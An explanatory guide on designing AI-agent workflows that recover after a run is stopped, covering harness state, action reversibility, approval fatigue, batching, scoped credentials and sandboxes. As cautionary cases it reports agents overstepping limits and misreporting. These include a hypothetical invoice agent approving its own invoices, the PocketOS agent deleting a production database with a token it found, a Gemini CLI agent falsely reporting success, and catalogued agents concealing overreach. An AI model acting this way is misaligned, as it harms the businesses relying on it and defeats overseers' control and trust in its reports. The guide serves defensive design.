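# How to design workflows that recover when an AI agent is stopped mid-task

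## What is left behind when an agent is stopped mid-task

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by operating other software. It reads files, runs commands, updates databases, sends messages and sometimes moves money. Organisations now leave agents running for hours without a person checking each step. Some runs have to end early because something broke, the agent began doing things it should not, or the model became unavailable. Whoever ends a run is left with a job that is partly finished, partly wrong and partly not started, and people are often waiting for it.

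Designing a workflow for recovery means deciding in advance how to get from the state a stopped agent leaves behind back to normal operation. Database engineers have worked on a version of this problem for decades, since programs have always crashed between two steps of a job, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The problem is harder with agents because they choose their steps as they go, so nobody can list in advance everything they will touch, and because part of the record of what happened comes from the same model whose judgement may be in doubt.

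### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) argues that a model becomes an agent only inside a harness, a layer of software that supplies at least tools to act with and a memory that carries over from call to call. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are harnesses for programming. The harness does not include the model's weights or the thing the agent works on, such as a company's code or its accounts.

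Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight components, four of which matter most for recovery. The sandbox limits which files, networks and processes the agent's code can reach. The permission model determines which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the harness blocks. Logging records the agent's behaviour, and the runtime saves progress, retries failed steps and enforces time limits. The sandbox and the permission model can fail separately, so an agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete everything in it.

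*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which the model and harness work. The harness sends the model its context, which is the instructions plus the earlier actions and their results. The model replies with a tool call, a request to run a command or use a service. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A run is one execution of a task, from its start until it finishes or is stopped. An effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the agent, and effects make stopping complicated.

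### An invented example: 1,200 invoices overnight

In a hypothetical example, a company gives an agent 1,200 supplier invoices to process overnight. The agent starts at 20:00 and handles 100 an hour. For each invoice, it makes an entry in the ledger, creates a payment order that waits for the 06:00 bank run, and emails the supplier. Some invoices need a manager's approval, but from 23:00 the agent approves those itself. A separate monitoring program flags this at 02:00, and the staff on duty stop the agent at 02:30.

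| Invoices | Number | Position at 02:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Processed 20:00 to 23:00 | 300 | Done, with no known reason for doubt |
| Processed 23:00 to 02:30 | 350 | Done but suspect; 28 wrongly approved; 12 urgent payments have already left the bank |
| Not yet processed | 550 | Untouched |

At 02:30 the staff know only that the agent was skipping a check and roughly when that began. Nobody knows yet that 28 invoices are bad, or which ones they are. The half hour between the flag and the stop added 50 invoices to those under suspicion.

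In the example, the stop falls neatly between two invoices, but a real stop can land after the harness has sent a request and before the response arrives, leaving it unclear whether the payment order exists. *Work Agents* (2026) gives a sensible rule for such a step: the next operation can build on one that is known to have gone through, but an operation with an uncertain outcome stays pending until someone inspects the actual state.

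### Where the state is

Stopping an agent ends the loop between model and tools but leaves everything the loop has already produced. These effects remain in four places: the agent's context and memory, the workspace it controls, outside services, and the work of other agents and people who have acted on its output.

The context is the most fragile of these. In the invoice run, it holds the agent's working account of 650 invoices and whatever reasoning led it to stop asking managers. *Quine* (2026), which treats agents as ordinary Unix processes, puts the context window in process memory, which the operating system clears when the process ends, while files on disk survive. The context therefore survives a stop only if the harness saved it elsewhere, and often the harness did not. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems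 built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, and shipped in containers (packages that a server can start, stop and replace). Of the 265 systems that need to carry state from one request to the next, 99 lose it on an ordinary restart. Another 11 keep it through a restart but lose it when an update replaces the container. Of the 56 assessable systems that pause for human input, 23 lose the paused run, so a request waiting for a manager's approval would disappear.

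A context that does survive records what the model believed, which may not match what happened. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a 2025 case in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them, listed the now empty source folder, and declared this stage complete. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Even a perfect copy of its context would have included the false belief that the folder had been created.

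Some agents keep long-term memory between runs, which can carry a problem from one run into the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, describes how a stored preference for fast checkout can become, over many interactions, permission to skip confirmation on purchases. If the invoice agent had saved a note that managers approve these invoices anyway, tomorrow night's run would start out relying on that assumption.

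The workspace consists of the files and running programs inside the agent's sandbox. It is the easiest place to repair, because the organisation owns all of it and can copy it before the run and restore it afterwards. Until the organisation restores it, any files the agent was editing when it stopped stay half edited. A clean-up script that deletes the sandbox on exit removes those files, but also deletes evidence of what the agent did.

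State held by an outside service is different because the agent can see and change it only through the operations the service offers. Guo and colleagues note that rewinding an agent's conversation does not undo a database update. In their example, a data-cleaning agent changes records in a remote database and writes a local report of the changes. If only the local files are restored, the report no longer matches the database. In the invoice case, the ledger, the bank and the email system are all outside services, though the company can at least correct its own ledger. Ding and colleagues observe that payments, messages and similar effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. The owner may not even have agreed to the agent's presence. Gertler and colleagues recount how OpenAI's models compromised third parties' systems during internal security tests in July 2026.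 Little research addresses rollback, which means returning state to an earlier version. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded offer any mechanism for it.

Outside services also keep going after the agent has stopped. Mastouri and colleagues found 22 systems that create sandboxes or other resources that cost money while they run. In 14 of them, a forced stop leaves those resources running, because the code to release them runs only during an orderly shutdown or does not exist. The invoice company's problem is more urgent. Of the 350 suspect payments, 338 are still waiting for the bank's 06:00 payment run and will go out even though the agent has stopped.

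Finally, people and programs may have already used the agent's output. A supplier who reads that payment is on its way may ship the next order. A second agent may have read the ledger at midnight and produced a cash forecast that somebody then used to decide on a transfer. Vanlightly points out that even an agent that only gathers information can do harm when people or software act on a wrong answer. Where agents share a memory, errors can spread without anyone acting on them. Ding and colleagues report a study in which bias in stored records of earlier runs passed to later agents, and no level of contamination was low enough to be safe. These effects are probably the hardest to clean up, because the harness logs what its own agent did but usually has no record of who read the result.

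### Why the run stopped, and what that does to the records

Anyone recovering the work will want to rely on the run's records and saved state, but how much they can depends on why the run stopped.

When a fault such as a crashed server or a lost connection stops an agent, the records are usually sound up to the last entry, and the main danger is losing them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first ran each session's harness, sandbox and log in a single container, so the session was lost when the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container, so that after a crash a new harness can fetch it and continue from the last recorded event. Keeping the log separate in this way is almost all that recovery from a plain fault requires.

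Mastouri and colleagues found that 54 of 61 systems that run agents in the background had no way to resume an interrupted run. When they interrupted two systems that can resume, both finished the job but repeated the interrupted step. If that step had sent an email or made a payment, it could have done so twice. After a fault, a workflow can therefore rely on the log, but it should check whether the final step already took effect before repeating it.

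When an agent is stopped for misbehaviour, its saved state may contain the cause. Resuming the invoice agent from its 02:25 state would restore a working agent that still approves invoices without asking. Everything it has produced since 23:00, when the misbehaviour began, is suspect, not just what it produced after the monitor detected the problem at 02:00.

The agent's own account of events also loses much of its value. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for a risk assessment covering February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to conceal what it was doing, and in five the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from their transcripts and other logs. This supports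 trusting a log written by the harness or an outside service over the agent's summary. The support is limited because the catalogue relies mostly on what companies chose to publish, and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that went unreported or unnoticed.

The agent's written reasoning is worth reading as evidence, but it can't be assumed to be a full and honest account of what the agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says developers should retain this reasoning, along with activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, because investigators can rarely find a cause without them. It also cites experiments in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

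The cause of a stop affects what should happen next. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into flaws in how developers built the system, conditions in its surroundings, and errors in the agent's understanding or decisions. Suppose a supplier's invoice contained hidden text telling the agent that approval was unnecessary. A new agent with a clean memory would be just as exposed to the same text in any of the 550 invoices still in the queue.

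An agent can also be stopped because its model is withdrawn. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The software developer Willison (2026) had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute that evening, and at 9:59 p.m. it received an error saying the model was not available and suggesting Opus 4.8 instead. An overnight run that started on Fable 5 at 8:00 p.m. Eastern would have stopped just under two hours in.

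Such an event leaves the log and the work as reliable as before, but the model that was going to continue from the saved state is gone, and another model may not use that state as well. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), the first systematic study of one model taking over another's half-finished programming task, points out that the second model inherits reasoning it would not have produced and mistakes it would not have made. There may also be technical obstacles to reusing even a complete saved context. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some Claude models tie each saved block of reasoning to the instructions, tool definitions and messages that preceded it, and a request can fail if the block appears in a different conversation.

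The staff on duty may not know at first why an agent stopped. In its old single-container design, Anthropic found that a bug in the harness, lost network data and a dead container all looked the same from outside. A run that has gone quiet might have any of these problems, or something worse. It seems wise to treat an unexplained stop as misbehaviour until somebody has investigated, because checking takes only a few hours and a misbehaving agent that is restarted without a check would resume what it was doing.

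### How long, and how much

Reliability engineers plan for outages with two numbers. The recovery time objective is the longest the organisation can tolerate being without the service. The recovery point objective is how much recent work it can tolerate losing, measured in time before the failure. A shop might accept four hours without its order system but only five minutes of lost orders. Both are business decisions, and the organisation has to make them before a failure because they determine how often to save state and how many people to keep on call.

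For the invoice company the bank run sets the first number. It has three and a half hours from the stop to decide what to do about 338 waiting payments. The untouched invoices are less urgent but not free: at 100 an hour, every hour without the agent or a substitute leaves another 100 invoices out of the morning's payments. (The last 200 were always going to miss it, as the full job would have taken until 08:00.)

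An agent's recovery point differs from the textbook case because saving state more often does not help when the agent has misbehaved. If the harness saves its state every five minutes, the company loses eight or nine invoices' worth of work in a crash. After misbehaviour, all the work back to 23:00 is in doubt, which is 350 invoices. Of these, 322 are fine, but the company cannot know that without checking them. Saving every minute would not reduce the 350, and the company can do so only by noticing the misbehaviour sooner and stopping the agent faster.

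When a supplier or a government withdraws the model, lost work matters much less than recovery time, which can be very long. Access to Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after it ended. A service log in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records that the software company Notion moved customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first night. An organisation with no second model ready, and nobody who could still process invoices by hand, would have needed a recovery time objective of about three weeks.

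## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

At 02:30 the invoice company's staff have to work out which of the agent's effects they can undo, how, and by when. They could have done this before the run started. The first design step is therefore to make an inventory of every action the agent can take, listing the system it touches, the kind of effect it has, how to undo that effect, and how long that remains possible.

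These inventories are getting longer. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents can also discover new tools while they run, so the inventory needs a rule for actions that aren't on it. The safest rule is to treat those actions as irreversible until someone has checked whether they can be undone.

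### Four classes of effect

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that sits between an agent and its tools. The system sorts effects into four classes, based on whether a later action can undo them and whether it can delay them.

A bufferable effect is one the system can prepare but hold back until the work is final, such as a file in a staging area. Discarding it leaves nothing to clean up. A reversible effect happens immediately, but a later action can restore the earlier state, such as setting a database field back to its old value. Some effects can be reversed only for a fee, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation charge. An irreversible effect, such as a sent email, cannot be undone, so any mistake has to be caught before it happens.

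The invoice agent has three kinds of effect, but its inventory needs four rows:

| Action | Class | Means of undoing it | If the agent does it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | Reversible | Post a correcting entry | The ledger shows the invoice twice |
| Ordinary payment order | Reversible until 06:00, irreversible afterwards | Cancel the order; after 06:00, ask the supplier to return the money | The supplier gets paid twice |
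| Urgent payment order | Irreversible from the start | Ask the supplier to return the money | The supplier gets paid twice |
| Email to supplier | Irreversible | None, though a correction can follow | The supplier gets a duplicate |

The payment rows show why one label per tool isn't enough. An ordinary payment order changes class at 06:00, when it can no longer be undone. The urgent order probably uses the same tool with one option set differently, and that option removes the undo altogether. Atomix handles this by classifying each call by its details as well as its tool. A general shell tool is harder to classify because a command can do almost anything. The designer can split it into narrower tools or give it the class of the worst thing it could do.

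### Undoing, repeating and delaying

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) argue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that the properties of an action don't reduce to one scale, which is a reason to keep these columns separate rather than rank actions from safe to dangerous. The properties that matter most here are reversibility, timing and idempotence. An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

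Deleting a file is idempotent, since a second deletion changes nothing, but it can't be undone without a backup. Adding €100 to an account balance can be undone, since anyone with access can subtract it, but it isn't idempotent, because every repeat adds another €100.

During a recovery, idempotence determines whether staff can safely repeat a step whose outcome is unknown. Reversibility determines whether they can undo its effect afterwards, and timing determines whether they had a chance to stop that effect before it happened.

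Designers can often make an action idempotent, or safe to repeat, by attaching a unique idempotency key so that the receiving service ignores a second copy. This prevents a duplicate payment after a crash, but not a payment that should never have been made. Atomix has an optional class for payments with such keys. It runs them immediately, as it does reversible effects, but doesn't require a way to undo them. That seems right for crashes but risky for misbehaviour, because a wrong payment would stand.

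### How Atomix holds effects back

Atomix groups effects that must stand or fall together into a transaction. Mohammadi and colleagues use the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. It goes like this:

1. The agent calls a tool through an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies what the call touches and assigns its class. The three reservations can be cancelled, so they run at once. The adapter holds the email and returns a message that it is queued.
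2. Atomix records each effect, along with the data the agent read before acting.
3. Once no calls are outstanding, the program running the agent seals the transaction, which means that nothing more can join it. A late effect causes Atomix to abort.
4. Atomix waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished. It then checks that the data the agent relied on hasn't changed, and runs any further check the designer has supplied.
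5. If everything passes, Atomix commits: it sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If something fails, such as the flight booking, it aborts, discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery from faults on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, by giving every tool call a 30% chance of failing. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no stray or duplicate effects. With Atomix, 17 of 30 runs (57%) were clean successes, compared with 0 to 7% for six of the alternatives. Without faults, the same agent with Atomix succeeded in six of ten runs, so the faults seem to have lowered its success rate only slightly, though the samples are small.

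Checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state and runs the steps again, did about as well as Atomix, with 16 of 30, but did much worse with irreversible effects. In 500 trials where the workflow failed and its email should not have gone out, checkpoint replay sent 200 emails, because repeating a step can send its message again. Sagas, which undo completed steps after a failure, sent 400. Atomix sent none, and it delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where sending was correct. Two older techniques also sent none, but they needed about 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. Atomix added less than eight microseconds per step, not counting time spent waiting for other work.

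These results rest on three assumptions. The first is complete mediation, meaning that every call with an effect goes through an adapter. If the agent can also send email directly from a shell, those messages bypass Atomix. The second is that the labels are correct. The third is that the program running the agent accurately reports when earlier work has finished. When Mohammadi and colleagues made it report too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order.

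Atomix also doesn't check whether a completed transaction should have been made. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions, but none after the researchers added a content check. It would likewise have committed the ledger entry, payment order and email for each invoice that the invoice agent wrongly approved, because none of those actions involves a fault.

Some actions can't wait for a commit. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent negotiating for a user, which has to send an offer to see how the other side reacts. For these actions, the designer has to rely on limits set beforehand, such as a maximum price, and accept that some offers will need to be withdrawn.

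### Where the labels come from

A designer can label a small set of tools by hand. The 20 adapters in the Atomix prototype took about 340 lines of code in total. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful set of questions for each tool. Does another tool exactly reverse its effect? Can the tool undo its own change under some condition? Does undoing the change leave some loss? Does the tool use up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use token? Does it send something outside the system, such as a message or a delivery?

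Kang and colleagues ask these questions in that order and stop at the first yes. For an inventory, it would be better to ask the last question first. Otherwise, a tool that changes an order and also emails the customer could be labelled reversible.

Suppliers can also label their own tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the four labels in MCP, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, does something irreversible, is idempotent, or reaches outside services. The labels don't cover how to undo an effect or how long it can be undone. Trofimov and Novikov, who surveyed their use, consider them too coarse for recovery.

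Many suppliers leave the labels out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, and each supplier's server labelled either all or none of its tools. Under the MCP standard, an unlabelled tool counts as destructive, and applications should distrust labels from unknown suppliers. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and development kits that run agents, and in 39 of them, labelling a tool as destructive did not change how the software handled it.

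A third option is to have a language model infer the labels. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 each tool's name, description and input format and asked what kinds of action it could perform, such as deleting, sending or spending. On 100 unseen tools, many of them deliberately hard, the model's full set of labels matched the human labels for 69%. In a simulation where the user had banned one kind of action, the labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. When Yan repeated the labeling on ten difficult tools, five got different labels. The model's confidence scores did little to flag these errors, as only three of 120 tools scored low enough to go to a person for review.

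POLAR combines hand-written labels with inference. People record how the tools in a domain relate to each other, and the program uses those records to look for a sequence of calls that would undo a proposed action. Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. If a step involves some loss, its score is the confidence in its label multiplied by one minus the loss, so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.855. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. An irreversible step scores zero, so it blocks the action whatever the other steps score. A language model can draft labels for new tools, but POLAR ignores them until a person approves them.

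Kang and colleagues tested six models in three customer-service settings, and the average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on retail tasks. In retail, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately ask for. In a separate airline test, a version with so few usable labels that it refused nearly every change gained about as much as the full system, so it is unclear whether searching for an undo sequence added anything beyond caution. Knowing that an action is irreversible is a good reason to check it, but does not justify refusing it automatically.

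Wrong labels can let through actions that can't be undone. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out because Atomix never held them. In a second test, wrong classes let 17 irreversible effects through in 200 trials. Adapters that listed too few of the resources a call touched caused 66 violations of the workflow's rules in 200 trials. Listing too many caused none, though it can make agents wait for each other unnecessarily. A designer who is unsure about an action should therefore choose the class that is harder to undo.

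### Who opens the gate

That caution causes more interruptions, because every action labelled irreversible must wait until a check or a person releases it. Yao and colleagues estimated the effect for 25 applications. By default, destructive tools could run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of the combinations of tool and application. If the applications asked for approval before running every tool not labelled safe, this would fall to 5.4%, the remainder being destructive tools wrongly labelled safe. But the applications would also ask for approval of harmless tools in 82.6% of combinations, up from 32.5%.

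People don't cope well with that many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

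The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Still, working developers describe similar habits. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully review an agent's code still often approve some of its actions without a close look. Among developers who knew of past security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others, and differences in how much they used agents didn't explain the gap.

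Letting people set rules in advance didn't work well when Yan tried it. The 35 participants who could choose between "allow", "ask" and "never" for four kinds of action chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of such actions.

The information in an approval request seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands. A typical request shows much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them.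 In 80 cases the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests make clear whether the user can reverse the action, which a good inventory already records.

All this suggests asking for human approval sparingly. Reversible actions inside a sandbox can run without it; *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that this cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. Automated checks can cover most of the rest, leaving a person to decide on the few actions that are both irreversible and serious. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, which is good advice when a classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands.

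### Holding the emails until 06:00

If the invoice company had asked an employee to approve every email, the employee would have received 100 requests an hour and answered 300 before the first bad one appeared. At the 5% catch rate that Anthropic's testers had late in a session, the employee would have caught one or two of the 28 wrongly approved invoices.

Holding all the emails until the 06:00 bank run would have worked far better and caused almost no inconvenience, since few suppliers read email overnight. When the staff stopped the agent at 02:30, all 650 emails would still have been in the queue. They could have released the 300 from before 23:00 and held the 350 suspect ones until someone had checked the invoices. Of those, 322 would have gone out, some of them late, and the company would have deleted the other 28, so no supplier would have shipped goods because of a payment the company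 was about to cancel.

This hold has to be longer than the one in Atomix, which would normally treat each invoice as its own transaction and release the email as soon as that invoice was finished. The extra hours give the company time to discover a problem that checks on individual invoices missed.

A timer alone isn't enough. If the monitoring program had missed the problem, the queue would have released about 1,000 emails at 06:00, including the bad ones. The release should also depend on a comparison with the managers' approval records, which the agent can't edit. That comparison would have found the 28 invoices without anyone reading all the emails, and the same check could have held back their payments.

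The 12 urgent payments can't wait until morning, so they need a different gate. Only three or four came in each hour, which is few enough for a person to review each one properly.

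## Limiting how much one run can damage

Holding the emails and payments until morning would have kept most of the invoice agent's mistakes inside the company, but the staff would still have had 350 suspect invoices to check. That number comes from a simple sum:

exposed actions = action rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

If a run processes 100 invoices an hour, and a fault takes three hours to detect and another half hour to stop, the run will process 100 × (3 + 0.5) = 350 invoices after the fault begins.

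Google's engineers rank risks to a service in a similar way. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown adds the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplies the sum by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. If the invoice agent failed this way every 90 days, the company could expect about 1,400 suspect invoices a year and could weigh that against the price of better monitoring. Brown warns that such inputs are often guesses and aims only to get them within an order of magnitude.

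A designer can use even rough numbers to decide where to spend effort. Stopping the agent in five minutes instead of 30 would have left the company with about 42 fewer suspect invoices, while noticing the fault in one hour instead of three would have left it with 200 fewer. Halving the agent's speed would halve the exposure, but the job would then take 24 hours. Designers have the least control over detection time, because nobody knows in advance which faults a monitor will miss. A workflow therefore needs some limits that apply even when nobody has noticed a fault.

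### Batches, caps and staged rollouts

Suppose the company releases the invoices 200 at a time, and the agent gets the next batch only after the previous one passes a check. If the check works, no more than 200 invoices can be exposed, however slow the monitoring program is. In the example, the first batch ends at 22:00 and passes. The fault begins at 23:00, halfway through the second batch, and the midnight check finds it after 100 invoices have been exposed. By then, only three or four urgent payments would have left the bank instead of 12.

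Batching limits the damage much less if the check after each batch is weak. Comparing the whole batch with the managers' approval records would reveal the fault, but reading a sample might not. If the 28 wrongly approved invoices are spread evenly, the second batch contains eight of them, and an employee who reads a random 20 of its 200 invoices has about a 42% chance of seeing none of the eight. In that case the agent would start the third batch, and there would be 300 suspect invoices by 02:00.

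Smaller batches reduce the number of invoices one run can damage, but they take longer. If each check takes 15 minutes and the agent waits for it, batches of 200 add 75 minutes to the night's work, and batches of 50 add almost six hours. The agent could instead keep working during the check, which raises the maximum number of damaged invoices from 200 to 225. That seems worthwhile for invoices, though it wouldn't be for urgent payments. Either way, the queue has to enforce the batch size, because an agent that has stopped asking managers for approval may also ignore an instruction to pause.

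Spending caps limit how much money an agent can spend, and rate caps limit how many actions it can take per hour. Google recommends a similar limit for automation in general, a change budget that only a person can increase once the software has used it up. A cap has to leave room for a normal busy night, so it misses errors that look like ordinary business, as the 28 bad invoices probably did. It also has to be enforced at a point that all the agent's actions pass through. If each run keeps its own count, two runs can spend twice the limit, whereas a cap enforced at the bank would cover every payment.

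The designer also has to decide what happens when the cap itself stops working. Google describes this choice for a system that can't load its access rules. It can let everyone in if it is built for reliability, or nobody if it is built for security. For payments, the secure option is clearly better, so they should wait if the program that counts spending goes down.

Staged rollout means giving a new version of an agent a small share of the work first, then increasing the share as long as the results are good. A new version of the invoice agent might handle 12 invoices on its first night and 120 on its second, with people doing the rest. This works well for catching faults that are present from the start. It would have missed the fault in the example, since the agent processed 300 invoices correctly before going wrong. The batch checks therefore have to continue after the rollout ends.

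### PocketOS: one request, nine seconds

Limiting the number of actions helps little when one action can do more damage than a night of bad invoices. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, lost its main database to a single request on Friday 24 April 2026.

Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an API token, which works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS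 had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for deletions too. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it instructions, required no confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume's backups were in the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing some newer customers who no longer had accounts in the restored database, and he expected that mismatch to take weeks to sort out.

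More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The 30-hour figure associated with the case comes from Crane and refers to this wait. It isn't quite the length of an outage, because by the time he published his account, PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with three months of data missing.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that this happened within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. Railway already had separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab, in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within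 ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay probably came from getting the problem to someone who could solve it.

Railway confirms that the agent used a token with access to the whole account and that the API carried out the deletion immediately. The nine-second figure and the token's original purpose come only from Crane. The evidence for the agent's motive is the weakest. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* argues that this doesn't explain the deletion, since a model can produce such a list simply because the rules are in its context. That seems right, but it also means the agent deleted the volume despite having been given the rules, so a designer shouldn't count a written rule as a limit.

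### Credentials that do one job

A token that could only change web domains would have saved PocketOS's database. Google divides access by role, location and time. Each job gets its own role, because anyone who takes over a job gets all of its role's access. Two services that handle different data should have different roles even when the same team runs both. Credentials also expire, which limits how long a stolen one is useful.

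The most valuable restriction on the invoice agent would have been to require an approval that only a manager's credential could create. Instead, the payment system accepted the agent's own mark that an invoice had been approved. If a manager's approval had been required, none of the 28 bad invoices would have been paid, even if the agent had skipped the question all night.

Credential expiry can also enforce the batches. The company could issue a credential that lasts for one batch and have the midnight check issue the next. The agent would then lose access after a failed check even if the harness didn't stop it. However, Google points out that if the system that issues new credentials breaks down, the old ones still expire and healthy work stops. A credential can also expire between a request and its response, again leaving the company unsure whether a payment order exists. Allowing a few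 minutes in which the agent can finish an invoice but not start one would avoid most such cases.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token gave full control and that customers had been asking for something better for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project, but admits that the easiest way to create a token produced an account-wide one. As he describes them, the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there. So a token restricted to staging would have stopped the deletion, but a production token created for domain changes presumably would not have.

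Testing a boundary can reveal gaps before an agent finds them. Google recommends regularly trying operations that the boundary should block and making sure they fail. For PocketOS, that would have meant trying to delete an empty test volume with the domain token.

Careful scoping fails if the agent can pick up a different credential, as happened here. Designers tend to think about the credentials they give an agent, but they should also think about the ones it could find. It is safer for a program outside the sandbox to hold the credential and add it to approved requests, so that the agent never sees it. Railway now steers agents towards a connection that uses short-lived tokens, stores none of them on disk, and provides a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse any tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is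 too strong.

### What a sandbox isolates

Had the agent been working in a sandbox that contained only the staging files, it would have had no token to find. Designers can build a sandbox from several kinds of barrier, and each leaves something shared:

| Barrier | What it isolates | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Container | One program's files and processes from others on the same machine | The machine's kernel, the core of its operating system |
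| Micro virtual machine | The same, with a separate kernel for each sandbox | The hardware and the hypervisor, the program that divides it up |
| Network limits | The sandbox from every address not on an approved list | Every service on the list |

Containers start quickly and use few resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel can expose everything on the machine. A micro virtual machine is a stripped-down virtual computer that starts almost as fast. Code that breaks the virtual machine's own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, which is much smaller and offers fewer places to attack. That makes a micro virtual machine the better choice for an agent that runs code nobody has read. Google notes that virtual machines on the same hardware can still leak information to each other or share an undiscovered flaw, and some cloud customers pay extra for machines of their own.

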